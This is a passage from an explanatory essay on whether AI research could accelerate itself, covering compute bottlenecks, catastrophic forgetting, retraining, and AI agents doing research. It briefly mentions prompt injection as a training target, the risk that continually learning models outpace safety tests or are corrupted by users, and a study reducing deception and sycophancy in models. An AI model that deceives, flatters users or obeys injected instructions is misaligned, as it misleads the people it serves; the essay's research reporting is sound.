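0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 100 = 0.208

of the old time, so research is only 4.8 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting as the part that AI can't improve:

| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Overall speed-up if the rest is 100 times as fast | Limit if the rest takes no time |
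|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times |

Waiting also weakens the feedback loop. If waiting initially takes up 20 per cent of the cycle, making the AI 1 per cent faster makes the whole cycle about 0.8 per cent faster. After the hundredfold speed-up, another 1 per cent makes the cycle only about 0.04 per cent faster. This kind of delay can make growth fade because it takes away a larger share of a strong model's advantage than of a weak one's.

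A laboratory can do some useful work while it waits, and the waiting share can shrink somewhat, but the calculation leaves out both possibilities. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that the last 5 per cent of a process can set its speed, but also that new technology sometimes avoids a bottleneck altogether. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies got around the bottlenecks of Western research and development by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture, though this still took years of trial and regulatory work.

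### When the world is a computer cluster

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI research hardly needs the outside world. Its experiments run on computers, and a program can score many of them as soon as they finish. Naam, who doubts that the loop can sustain itself, still expects superhuman performance in fields where software can generate and check unlimited training data "without waiting on the physical world or humans". He includes parts of computer science and coding among these fields, though he thinks checking whether a program does what people want is less clear-cut.

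Whitfill and Wu report that discoveries by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that uses this kind of feedback, cut the training time of a large language model by 1 per cent. Such small gains compound, and 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent would halve the training time. A computer cluster measures this time, so the feedback comes from outside the model, which is all that the argument about growth requires of real-world feedback.

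This feedback requires computing power, though. If automated researchers propose ten times as many ideas, the laboratory needs ten times as many chips to test them all at the same size, or it must run smaller tests. Small tests can be misleading. Suppose one training method's error falls by 11 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, while a rival's error is 20 per cent higher in the smallest test but falls by 15 per cent. In a run 100 times that size, the rival's error is still about 9 per cent higher. The rival overtakes at about 9,000 times that size, and at a million times its error is 9 per cent lower. A laboratory that compared only small runs would discard the method that works better in large ones. It could avoid this mistake by measuring how quickly each error falls as compute increases, but only if random variation is small and both trends continue.

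A key question in Josephson's guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. If so, researchers can't see the full benefit of such a change without a large run. The article also says that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. It isn't clear which of these two points matters more.

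### Whether researchers can replace chips

If better researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments, a shortage of chips need not stop self-improvement. They might choose experiments more carefully, or design small ones that reveal more. But if every idea eventually needs a large test, extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu looked for the answer in the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They put together 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and used them to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. It describes how far a company shifts from staff to chips when chips become relatively cheaper:

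research compute per employee = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a σ of 2 raises compute per employee by 21 per cent, while a σ of 0 leaves it unchanged. When σ is above 1, adding researchers can keep speeding up work on a fixed number of chips. When it is below 1, the chips limit how fast the work can go, however many researchers are added. In that case, growth could explode only if φ, the effect of past progress on further progress, were above 1 by itself. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

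The calculation with ordinary units of computation gave a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that staff made up a smaller share of the cost, as expected when one input can replace the other.

Their other calculation replaced units of computation with experiments close to the size of the latest models:

frontier experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

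Here *x* is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still be informative enough. If a run at a thousandth of full size is enough, *x* is 1,000. Leading models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if experiments were essential. This time σ was −0.10, which the economic model doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

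The same data support opposite answers, and the data are weak. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

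The estimate of 2.58 isn't robust either. Leaving out the years before 2020 lowered it to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

A σ below 1 need not mean that the ceiling is low. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case equivalent to a σ of 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight today, the ceiling with fixed compute is

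2^(σ/(1 − σ))

This gives a factor of 2 when σ is 0.5, 32 when it is 0.83, and about 300 at the 0.89 from Whitfill and Wu's check. At 30 times today's pace, ten years of research would take four months. So a compute bottleneck could prevent unlimited acceleration but still allow a very large burst of progress. But the formula also implies that, when σ is 0.83, today's researchers would be only 32 times as productive with infinitely many chips. If that seems too low, there is reason to doubt the ceiling on gains from extra labour too.

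Better AI might also raise *x* by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as fixed, which in effect assumes that AI never becomes better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. If *x* kept growing, the same chips would yield more and more useful experiments.

Running the automated researchers takes chips too. Cunningham and colleagues list both this inference compute and experimental compute as possible bottlenecks, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between the two uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs the researchers, though it says that experimental compute could also be a bottleneck. The actual conditions for an explosion may therefore be stricter than the ones it gives.

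Past data may never settle the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that existing estimates of the returns to research come from years when compute was growing rapidly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better ideas from that of more compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that new experiments would help most. For example, a laboratory could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve.

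### From code to other work

A model can't learn from computation alone whether a patient recovered or a customer came back. Even people who expect AI research to speed up disagree about how quickly the gains would reach work that depends on this kind of feedback.

Tom Davidson expects AI to find much better ways to learn from limited data. Transformer gives the example of driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars. If an AI quickly learned law, computer games and drug discovery from digital tasks, Davidson would take this as a sign that it had found a general way of learning. A small sample of real tasks could then confirm it.

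The teenager shows that such learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would work out how to do it within months. The teenager's 20 hours also come after some 16 years of watching objects move and people behave. Dina reports LeCun's view that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. A model without that background may need far more practice, even with an equally good learning algorithm.

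Reed objects that efficient learning doesn't help when the data don't exist. He applies this to AI research as well, which includes coordinating dozens of research projects, running clusters the size of small cities and producing chips. People learn much of this on the job and never write it down. In Transformer's account, these frictions would stretch the take-off over several more years, but this doesn't imply that progress would stop.

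Developers are spending money to try to get around this problem, partly on training environments, which are programs where a model can take actions and earn rewards, much as in a video game. An environment for office work might contain a simulated mailbox, a calendar and a list of tasks, with a program that scores the result. The model can practise in many copies at once and make mistakes without harming anybody.

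Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data, which includes more than environments, has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Some people guess that the companies also use about 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. Davidson thinks the market will supply what is missing.

So far, scarce human expertise limits how quickly the supply of training environments can grow. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these environments for several leading AI companies. Some of the environments teach models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Designing realistic attacks takes security experts, and McIntyre says there are only so many top experts to hire. He warns that anyone who tries to expand production too quickly will "just produce slop".

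AI could write the environments itself, but it would build its own misunderstandings into them. If simulated customers accept an apology 60 per cent of the time and real customers only 30 per cent, a model will learn to apologise too often, and more practice in the simulation won't correct this. The data-processing inequality implies that a simulation can't supply facts about real customers that nobody put into it. Simulation therefore suits software and well-understood physics much better than management. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that developers will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field.

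### What automated laboratories can speed up

An AI system could also collect the missing data itself. Silver and Sutton expect agents to design and run experiments in materials science, medicine and hardware design, for instance by controlling a robotic arm, and to learn continually from the results. This is a forecast, and their essay gives no measurements.

Such a laboratory is a closed loop if the system uses each result to choose the next experiment without waiting for a person. Robots can work through the night and run many tests side by side, but they can't make a week-long reaction finish in a day. Suppose that a laboratory is looking for the best of a million temperature settings, and that each test shows whether the best setting is higher or lower than the one it tried. If every test takes a week, the search looks like this:

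| Tests run side by side | Rounds needed | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 weeks |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 6 weeks |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 3 weeks |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 2 weeks |

The first few robots save many weeks. Going from 99 parallel tests to 999 saves only one more week, and finishing in a single week would take 999,999 tests. A better model could save rounds by ruling out most settings in advance, but researchers would still need at least one test to check its prediction. Real searches usually need more tests because they involve many variables and noisy results. Counting experiments per day can therefore overstate how much faster an automated laboratory has become, because the time to a confirmed result may have changed much less.

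### Which acceleration would suffer

A lack of outside feedback would at first do little to slow the improvement of AI algorithms, because the narrow capabilities that help with this work can improve using results produced on the computing cluster. Compute is more likely to be the limit. If researchers can't substitute for chips, self-improvement will eventually need more chips, and its speed will then depend on how fast people or machines can build factories and power stations.

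Broad capabilities would suffer much sooner, especially in medicine, management and manufacturing, where results arrive slowly and simulations are poor. Improvement in these fields could still be exponential if each round of feedback brought a proportionate gain, but it would be slow. With a loop strength of 1.5 and a six-month delay, Burtsev's limit on an extra gain was 2.25-fold a year. If each round has to wait two years for a trial or a factory, the limit falls to about 1.22-fold a year.

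## Learning that lasts

Feedback from the world improves a system only if the system keeps what it learns. The sceptics' third premise is that language models don't keep it. Their weights stay fixed during use, and whatever they learn in one session is gone by the next.

Continual learning would remove this limit. Yang (2026), in the slides for his thesis defence, specifies that the new knowledge must go into the model's weights. That excludes most of what AI products offer as "memory". The usual substitutes keep the lesson somewhere else, or add it to the weights much later:

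| Method | Where the lesson sits | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends | Limited space |
| Saved notes | A file that the model can read later | Until somebody deletes it | Covers only what the model can put into words |
| Retrieval | A database that a program searches for relevant passages | Until somebody deletes it | The search has to find the right passage |
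| Periodic retraining | The next model's weights | As long as that model is in use | Long delay |
| Continual learning | The current model's weights | As long as that model is in use | May damage older knowledge |

The first three never change the model itself. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. Notes work quite well for facts, such as a client's preference for short paragraphs, but it is much harder to write a note that turns a poor negotiator into a good one.

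### Why new learning overwrites old

A developer can add knowledge to a finished model by training it further, but the weights that change also hold what the model already knows. A toy model with two weights is enough to show the problem:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model has learned from its old task that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and both weights equal 1. In the new task, the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. The model's answer is 1, so training raises w₁ until it reaches 3. Training doesn't change w₂ because the second input is zero. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has risen from 2 to 4.

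Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right, but training missed that solution because the new example contained no information about the old task. Once a model does the old task as well as it can, each step towards the new task can only leave its performance on the old one unchanged or make it worse.

This is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first observed it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may suffer from it more. Various techniques reduce it, but theory has offered little insight into when and why it occurs (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026, *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*).

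One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. If training alternates between the two tasks above, the weights settle at 3 and −1. But the developer needs to have kept the old data and has to spend compute training on it again. If nine-tenths of the mixture is old text, learning a book of 100,000 tokens takes a million tokens of training.

A remedy that needs less computing, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, arranged in a grid *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* might be 4,096 by 8 and *A* 8 by 4,096. Training changes only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many, and removing the addition restores the old model exactly. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. According to Transformer, the method works for small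 updates but can't handle larger changes in skill. The addition also works with only one base model, so the developer has to train a new one whenever the base model changes.

### Slow learning is a separate problem

A model that never forgot anything might still learn too slowly to be useful. Sample efficiency concerns how many examples a learner needs to learn something. Suppose a video editor gets 20 corrections a week from her employer. A person can learn a lot from six months of these, or 520 corrections, but a training method that needs 10,000 examples would require almost ten years of them.

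Copies of a model can pool the examples they collect. If 1,000 copies each get 20 corrections a week, together they reach 10,000 in half a week. This works for lessons that apply everywhere, such as how to use a new programming tool. It doesn't work for one employer's taste, because the other 999 copies learn nothing about it.

Yang describes learning from small, specialised datasets after pretraining as "highly data-inefficient", even though developers can update a model's weights whenever they like. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, thinks researchers in this field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Preventing forgetting would let developers keep training a model for years, but the model would still need as much data to learn each new thing.

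### The case that this blocks automated research

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. He rated language models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips, which he found impressive, but they did not improve however long he worked with them. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what his audience responded to, without anyone building a training environment for each part of their job.

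He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who have never touched one. The teacher sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes better instructions for the next. However good the instructions get, no pupil will play well, because playing takes practice.

Patel grants that models learn within a session. After he had rewritten a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones improved, but this understanding of his style disappeared when the session ended. Programs such as Claude Code extend a session by periodically replacing its history with a summary. Patel found that Claude would then often undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary didn't record the reason for it. If each summary keeps 90 per cent of the important details from the one before, only about 35 per cent of the original details remain after ten summaries. An automated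 researcher with this weakness would keep retrying ideas that its team had already ruled out.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel a few months later, according to Transformer. He also told Patel that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which suggests that they would learn too little from each lesson even if they remembered them all.

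There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a model can learn to keep learning by imitating people who do. Suppose a program learns a video game by trial and error over a million rounds, adjusting its weights throughout. A transformer is then trained on the record to predict the program's moves. It may well be able to play as the program did at any recorded stage. But if developers freeze the transformer's weights and give it a game nobody has recorded, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million rounds of weight changes using only temporary calculations. In the same way, a frozen model might imitate a first-year medical student and an experienced surgeon without being able to progress from one to the other.

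How much this matters depends on how much a model can learn within its context window, the text it can take in at once. Transformers can imitate a few steps of weight adjustment as they read, which may be enough to get used to a new codebase. It may not be enough for a whole new field, where each idea rests on others that weren't in the training data either. A large enough window would hold a textbook on such a field, but a model that had only read it might be unable to criticise it or add a chapter. This limit doesn't apply if a laboratory keeps changing the weights through reinforcement learning or retraining, because the training code then does the learning and the model doesn't have to imitate it.

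### Whether context and notes are enough

Amodei's first reply was that AI could do without continual learning. In a July interview with the Big Technology Podcast (2025), he imagined a Nobel laureate in biology who can't absorb anything new. He said this would be a serious handicap, but that ten million such people would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

By February 2026, Amodei had a more specific reply, based on programming. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code, and that Claude's lack of a year's experience at the company isn't one of the main complaints. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase is an external memory. Amodei answered that a new employee may take six months to understand a codebase, whereas the model does so by reading it. Both could be right about programming. If so, they disagree about how many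 other jobs leave such a complete written record. AI research leaves a fairly good one, in code, logs and results.

A longer context window would extend the same approach. Amodei estimates that a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens, and he sees no reason why a window couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what someone hears in a lifetime. He calls this an engineering problem, though not a small one. For every token in the window, a model stores intermediate results that it uses to process later tokens. For a single conversation, a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would use 328 gigabytes of memory for a million tokens and 33 terabytes for 100 million. Patel noted that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but have grown far less since, and that users report worse results when a window is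 very full. Amodei suggested that results may worsen because developers train a model on shorter texts than they later let it read.

Others doubt that the distinction between context and weights will matter much in practice. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents the argument that good retrieval and large context windows may be enough, much as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Nathan Lambert expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The case is stronger for information than for skill, since nobody has shown that a longer context window would have helped the saxophone pupils.

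People at Anthropic also predicted that the problem would be solved. In the July 2025 interview, Amodei cited some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems", and recalled that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle until reinforcement learning dealt with it. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By February 2026, Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But Patel expected slower progress. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that in 2026 laboratories would release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

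Published research from 2026 fits Patel's timetable better than Douglas's. In a March thesis, Yang still treated learning from small collections as an open problem, and a system that Alibaba researchers described in November did not change the model's weights. Laboratories may have better unpublished methods. Patel has since come to expect automated research much sooner, so he presumably thinks either that AI research doesn't need humanlike learning on the job or that such learning will arrive very soon.

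### Writing new knowledge into the weights

A model learns linear algebra from countless textbooks, forum posts and programs, but an obscure novel or a new codebase may appear in its training data only once, in one wording. Yang's method, EntiGraph, adds variety. It lists the people, things and ideas in a document and prompts a language model to explain how they are related in that document. A document with 30 items has 435 pairs, so one article can yield hundreds of different texts. Rephrasing the same article repeatedly produced too little variety.

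Yang tried this with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters on 265 specialised books and articles, about 1.8 million tokens. Training raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent when it couldn't consult the text. The original model scored 60.4 per cent when it could consult the text, so training gave about four-fifths of the improvement that access to the text gave. The trained model scored 62.6 per cent when it could consult the text too. Knowledge in the weights therefore added a little to retrieval, at least on questions about what a text contains. The experiment didn't test whether the model had acquired a skill.

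EntiGraph follows a procedure that people designed, whereas in SEAL (self-adapting language models) a model learns to write its own training material. The model writes several sets of notes on a document, and a program trains a separate copy of the model on each set and tests it with questions about the document. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write notes like those that produced the best copy. This takes a lot of computation, because five sets of notes for each of 100 documents require 500 small training runs. It also needs somebody to supply the questions, and does nothing by itself to protect older knowledge.

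Sparse memory finetuning addresses that second problem. The model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. Training on new text changes only the slots that the model uses much more often for that text than for ordinary text. If the table has a million slots and a lesson changes 500, 99.95 per cent of the table stays the same. In the two-weight example, the damage occurred because the old and new tasks shared w₁. Sparse memory finetuning tries to avoid this by changing weights that the old tasks hardly use. The human brain seems to do something similar. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually.

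Google Research has borrowed the idea of learning at different speeds. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, generalises this to parts that change at several different rates. The fast parts can adapt to new conditions while the slow ones retain what they learned earlier. Suppose one number moves 10 per cent of the way towards each new observation and another moves 0.1 per cent. If conditions change for 50 observations, the fast number covers 99.5 per cent of the distance to the new value and the slow one covers 5 per cent, so the slow number is still close to its old value when the old conditions return. The design also needs a way to choose which lessons pass from the fast part to the slow one, which is difficult.

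Training a model on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training, can also limit forgetting. Suppose a question has two good answers, one of which the model gives 30 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, and all its other answers are wrong. If the model imitates a textbook that uses the rarer answer, that answer's probability has to rise a hundredfold. If a program rewards both good answers, the model can keep the proportion between them and end up giving the more common one 97 per cent of the time, which takes only about a threefold rise. Smaller changes in behaviour tend to disturb less of what the model already knows. But like other training on rewards, this method can't teach a fact that never turns up among the model's attempts.

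Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he and Javed developed. Even if he is right, sample efficiency would remain a problem, and of the methods discussed here, only EntiGraph and SEAL do much to improve it.

### Learning without touching the weights

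*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a system can get by improving only its written instructions, skills and memories. Its benchmark is built around an imaginary law firm whose 9,288 files contain about 108 million tokens, far more than current context windows hold. The system could learn from 150 tasks, and the final test used another 100.

Copies of one model attempt the training tasks in parallel. Other copies read the feedback, work out what went wrong and edit the instructions and skills. They repeat the affected tasks and a sample of tasks already completed successfully, and keep an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. Each editing copy handles one area of law, and another copy merges the edits and keeps notes on how the learning went.

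On the test tasks, the share of completely correct answers rose from 30 to 55 per cent with the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model and from 35 to 46 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash. DeepSeek's answers met 80 per cent of the marking criteria on average before learning and 84 per cent afterwards, a much smaller rise. Most of the benefit came from turning nearly right answers into completely correct ones. For example, one task asked for the latest signed deal with a "no-shop" covenant, in which a seller promises not to look for other buyers. Before learning, Qwen accepted only clauses with that heading. Afterwards it judged clauses by what they prohibited and found a later deal. The system had written down something closer to a lawyer's judgement than to a remembered fact.

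The gains depended on outside feedback. When the models read the files and practised on tasks they had created themselves, DeepSeek needed about a fifth to a quarter fewer search steps, but neither model's accuracy improved much. The accuracy gains came from tasks with marking criteria, which a third model, Qwen3.8-Max, applied. Because there were only 100 test tasks, chance could explain part of Qwen's 11-point gain, but it could hardly explain DeepSeek's 25-point gain.

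This isn't continual learning by Yang's definition. Zhu and colleagues say they are still working on extending the process to the model and its harness, and they expect the notes to become training data for that step. A laboratory can give notes to the next model on the day it arrives, which is an advantage over a LoRA addition.

### Retraining as a substitute

Retraining lets a laboratory's models learn from experience one generation at a time, and every copy of the new model starts with those lessons. Patel's own ratings show how much models can improve this way. In June 2025 he gave them five out of ten for tasks that included choosing clips. By February 2026 he gave them perhaps seven for choosing clips, although none had learned anything from working with him.

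The main cost is delay. A lesson from a random day waits, on average, for half the interval between models, plus the time it takes to train and test the next one. Burtsev's limit, under which an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of *R* per delay, shows why the interval matters. With an *R* of 1.5 and the average wait as the delay, the limits are:

| Interval between models | Training and testing | Average wait | Limit on growth of an extra gain |
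|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | 10 months | 1.6-fold a year |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.25-fold a year |
| 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 4-fold a year |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months | 26-fold a year |

Anthropic's two-week wait would lower the limit in the third row to about 3.4-fold. If *R* is below 1, shorter intervals only produce the same limited gain sooner.

Until the next model arrives, agents have to rediscover what others have found. If a fix takes an hour to work out and 1,000 agents need it every day, they spend over 100,000 hours on it in 3.5 months. A shared file of notes would avoid most of that work. Notes are quick but shallow, so they complement retraining, which is slower but can change how a model reasons. Neither recovers a lesson that nobody recorded, even if models are retrained more often.

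Retraining from scratch every month costs twelve times as much as retraining once a year, if the runs are the same size. A laboratory can save money by updating its last model instead, but the update may overwrite older knowledge, which is also a problem in continual learning. The more often a laboratory retrains, the more it needs methods to prevent this loss.

There is also a practical reason to keep separate generations. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. If safety tests take three weeks and the model changes every day, the results describe a model that is 21 versions old. A model that learned from every user would also learn from users trying to corrupt it.

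Whether forgetting makes growth fade or only slows it depends on whether stronger models would gain more from remembering than weaker ones. Suppose a weaker model starts a project at 100 units of output and could improve by 10 per cent on the job, while a stronger one starts at 120 and could improve by 50 per cent. If both retained their lessons, they would reach 110 and 180, a lead of 64 per cent for the stronger model. If both forgot everything, the lead would be only 20 per cent, so each improvement in the models would contribute less to research and the loop would be weaker. In Recursa, DeepSeek gained more than twice as many points as Qwen from the same 150 tasks, which hints that models differ in how much they gain from experience. But with only two models, whose relative strength is unknown, the result can't settle whether stronger models gain more.

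For AI research, retraining and notes look like a tolerable substitute for continual learning, because the laboratory owns the records and wants every copy to have the lessons. Patel thinks that AI systems that learned on the job and pooled what they learned might quickly become a superintelligence, even without better algorithms. But in much other work, the developer would need customers' permission to pool the lessons. A law firm that spent a year teaching an AI system how it negotiates would be unlikely to let the developer pass those lessons to a copy working for the other side.

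## How well AI agents do AI research

The case for compounding improvement rests largely on work that AI agents already do. A typical research project involves choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing tests, writing code, running experiments, judging the results and, usually, abandoning an idea that isn't working. Agents now beat skilled people at some of these steps and do others badly. Most of their successes come from tasks where a program can score every attempt.

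### Improving a program against a score

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by trial and error. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. A language model proposes changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The method can work even if most proposals are useless, as long as scoring is reliable and takes little compute. If one proposal in 500 cuts a program's running time by 1 per cent, 10,000 proposals will produce about 20 such cuts, which together save 18 per cent.

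Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones in a kernel (a low-level routine that runs directly on the chips) used in its Gemini models. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster and produced the 1 per cent saving in training time mentioned earlier. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model only has to check them, and that this made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), a METR note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, quotes both results from the companies' announcements.

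The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies a similar search to the agent itself. A coding agent edits its own code, and the new version is then tested on two programming benchmarks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain that these scores determine which agents stay in a branching archive, while some parts of the search process never change. The archive lets the search return to an older agent if a series of changes stops producing improvements. The design rests on the assumption that an agent that does better on the benchmarks is also better at improving agents, which is plausible for programming because editing an agent is itself programming.

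Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small version of the same kind of work. Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real training speed-up, because the number depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google's engineers had presumably removed the easy inefficiencies from Gemini's code long before AlphaEvolve saved another 1 per cent. Comparing the Claude models with each other is more informative, since the starting code and the checks stayed the same.

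### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem from this field, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each copy started from a slightly different and deliberately vague suggestion. The copies shared their findings on a forum and sent their methods to a server, which returned a score:

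share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or roughly $22 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so some of what the agents found may work only on the models they experimented on.

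A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, dealt with this weakness more directly. Agents looked for training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once without reducing its general ability much. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on.

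The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, using a measure called "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that each group closed. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of this gap and the researchers 20 per cent. If a model had started out honest in 60 per cent of test cases, the agents would have raised that to 94 per cent and the researchers to 68 per cent.

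The comparison was uneven because the people had up to eight hours to develop a method and could submit it only once, while the agents repeatedly tested and revised theirs. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing an excellent method, 50 attempts have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one. Part of the agents' lead may come from feedback rather than better ideas. This may not matter much to a laboratory, which can run agents through many more rounds than it could ask of 28 experts.

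Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results, so agents may not need experienced people to supply hypotheses for problems of this kind. People still had to identify the ten failures and build the benchmarks for them.

### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that no program can score. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether developers can break down and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

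Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of credits for using the model, separate funds for renting chips and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. Both were clear rejections, but the agents had not done badly at every step:

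| Step | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing, because the authors supplied it |
| Forming hypotheses | Proposed reasonable ideas, close to the authors' own first ideas |
| Designing tests | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Writing code | Fixed every fault they met except one bug in the agent software |
| Running experiments | Ran hundreds, using hundreds of hours of chip time |
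| Judging results | Found many of the flaws, but gave serious and minor ones similar weight |
| Abandoning ideas | Dropped hypotheses too early, but never restarted a failing project |

The poor tests were a large part of the problem. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent, which was working on a detector, considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. Small tests often miss real effects. If a test has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three good ideas once each will reject all three about a third of the time. The detector agent concluded from its failures that a detector of the required kind could not exist. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

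Lack of money or time doesn't explain the result. Both agents spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared its project finished hours before the deadline, just after its automated reviewer rejected the paper again. That reviewer was another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting, whereas a human researcher with four days left might well have started again.

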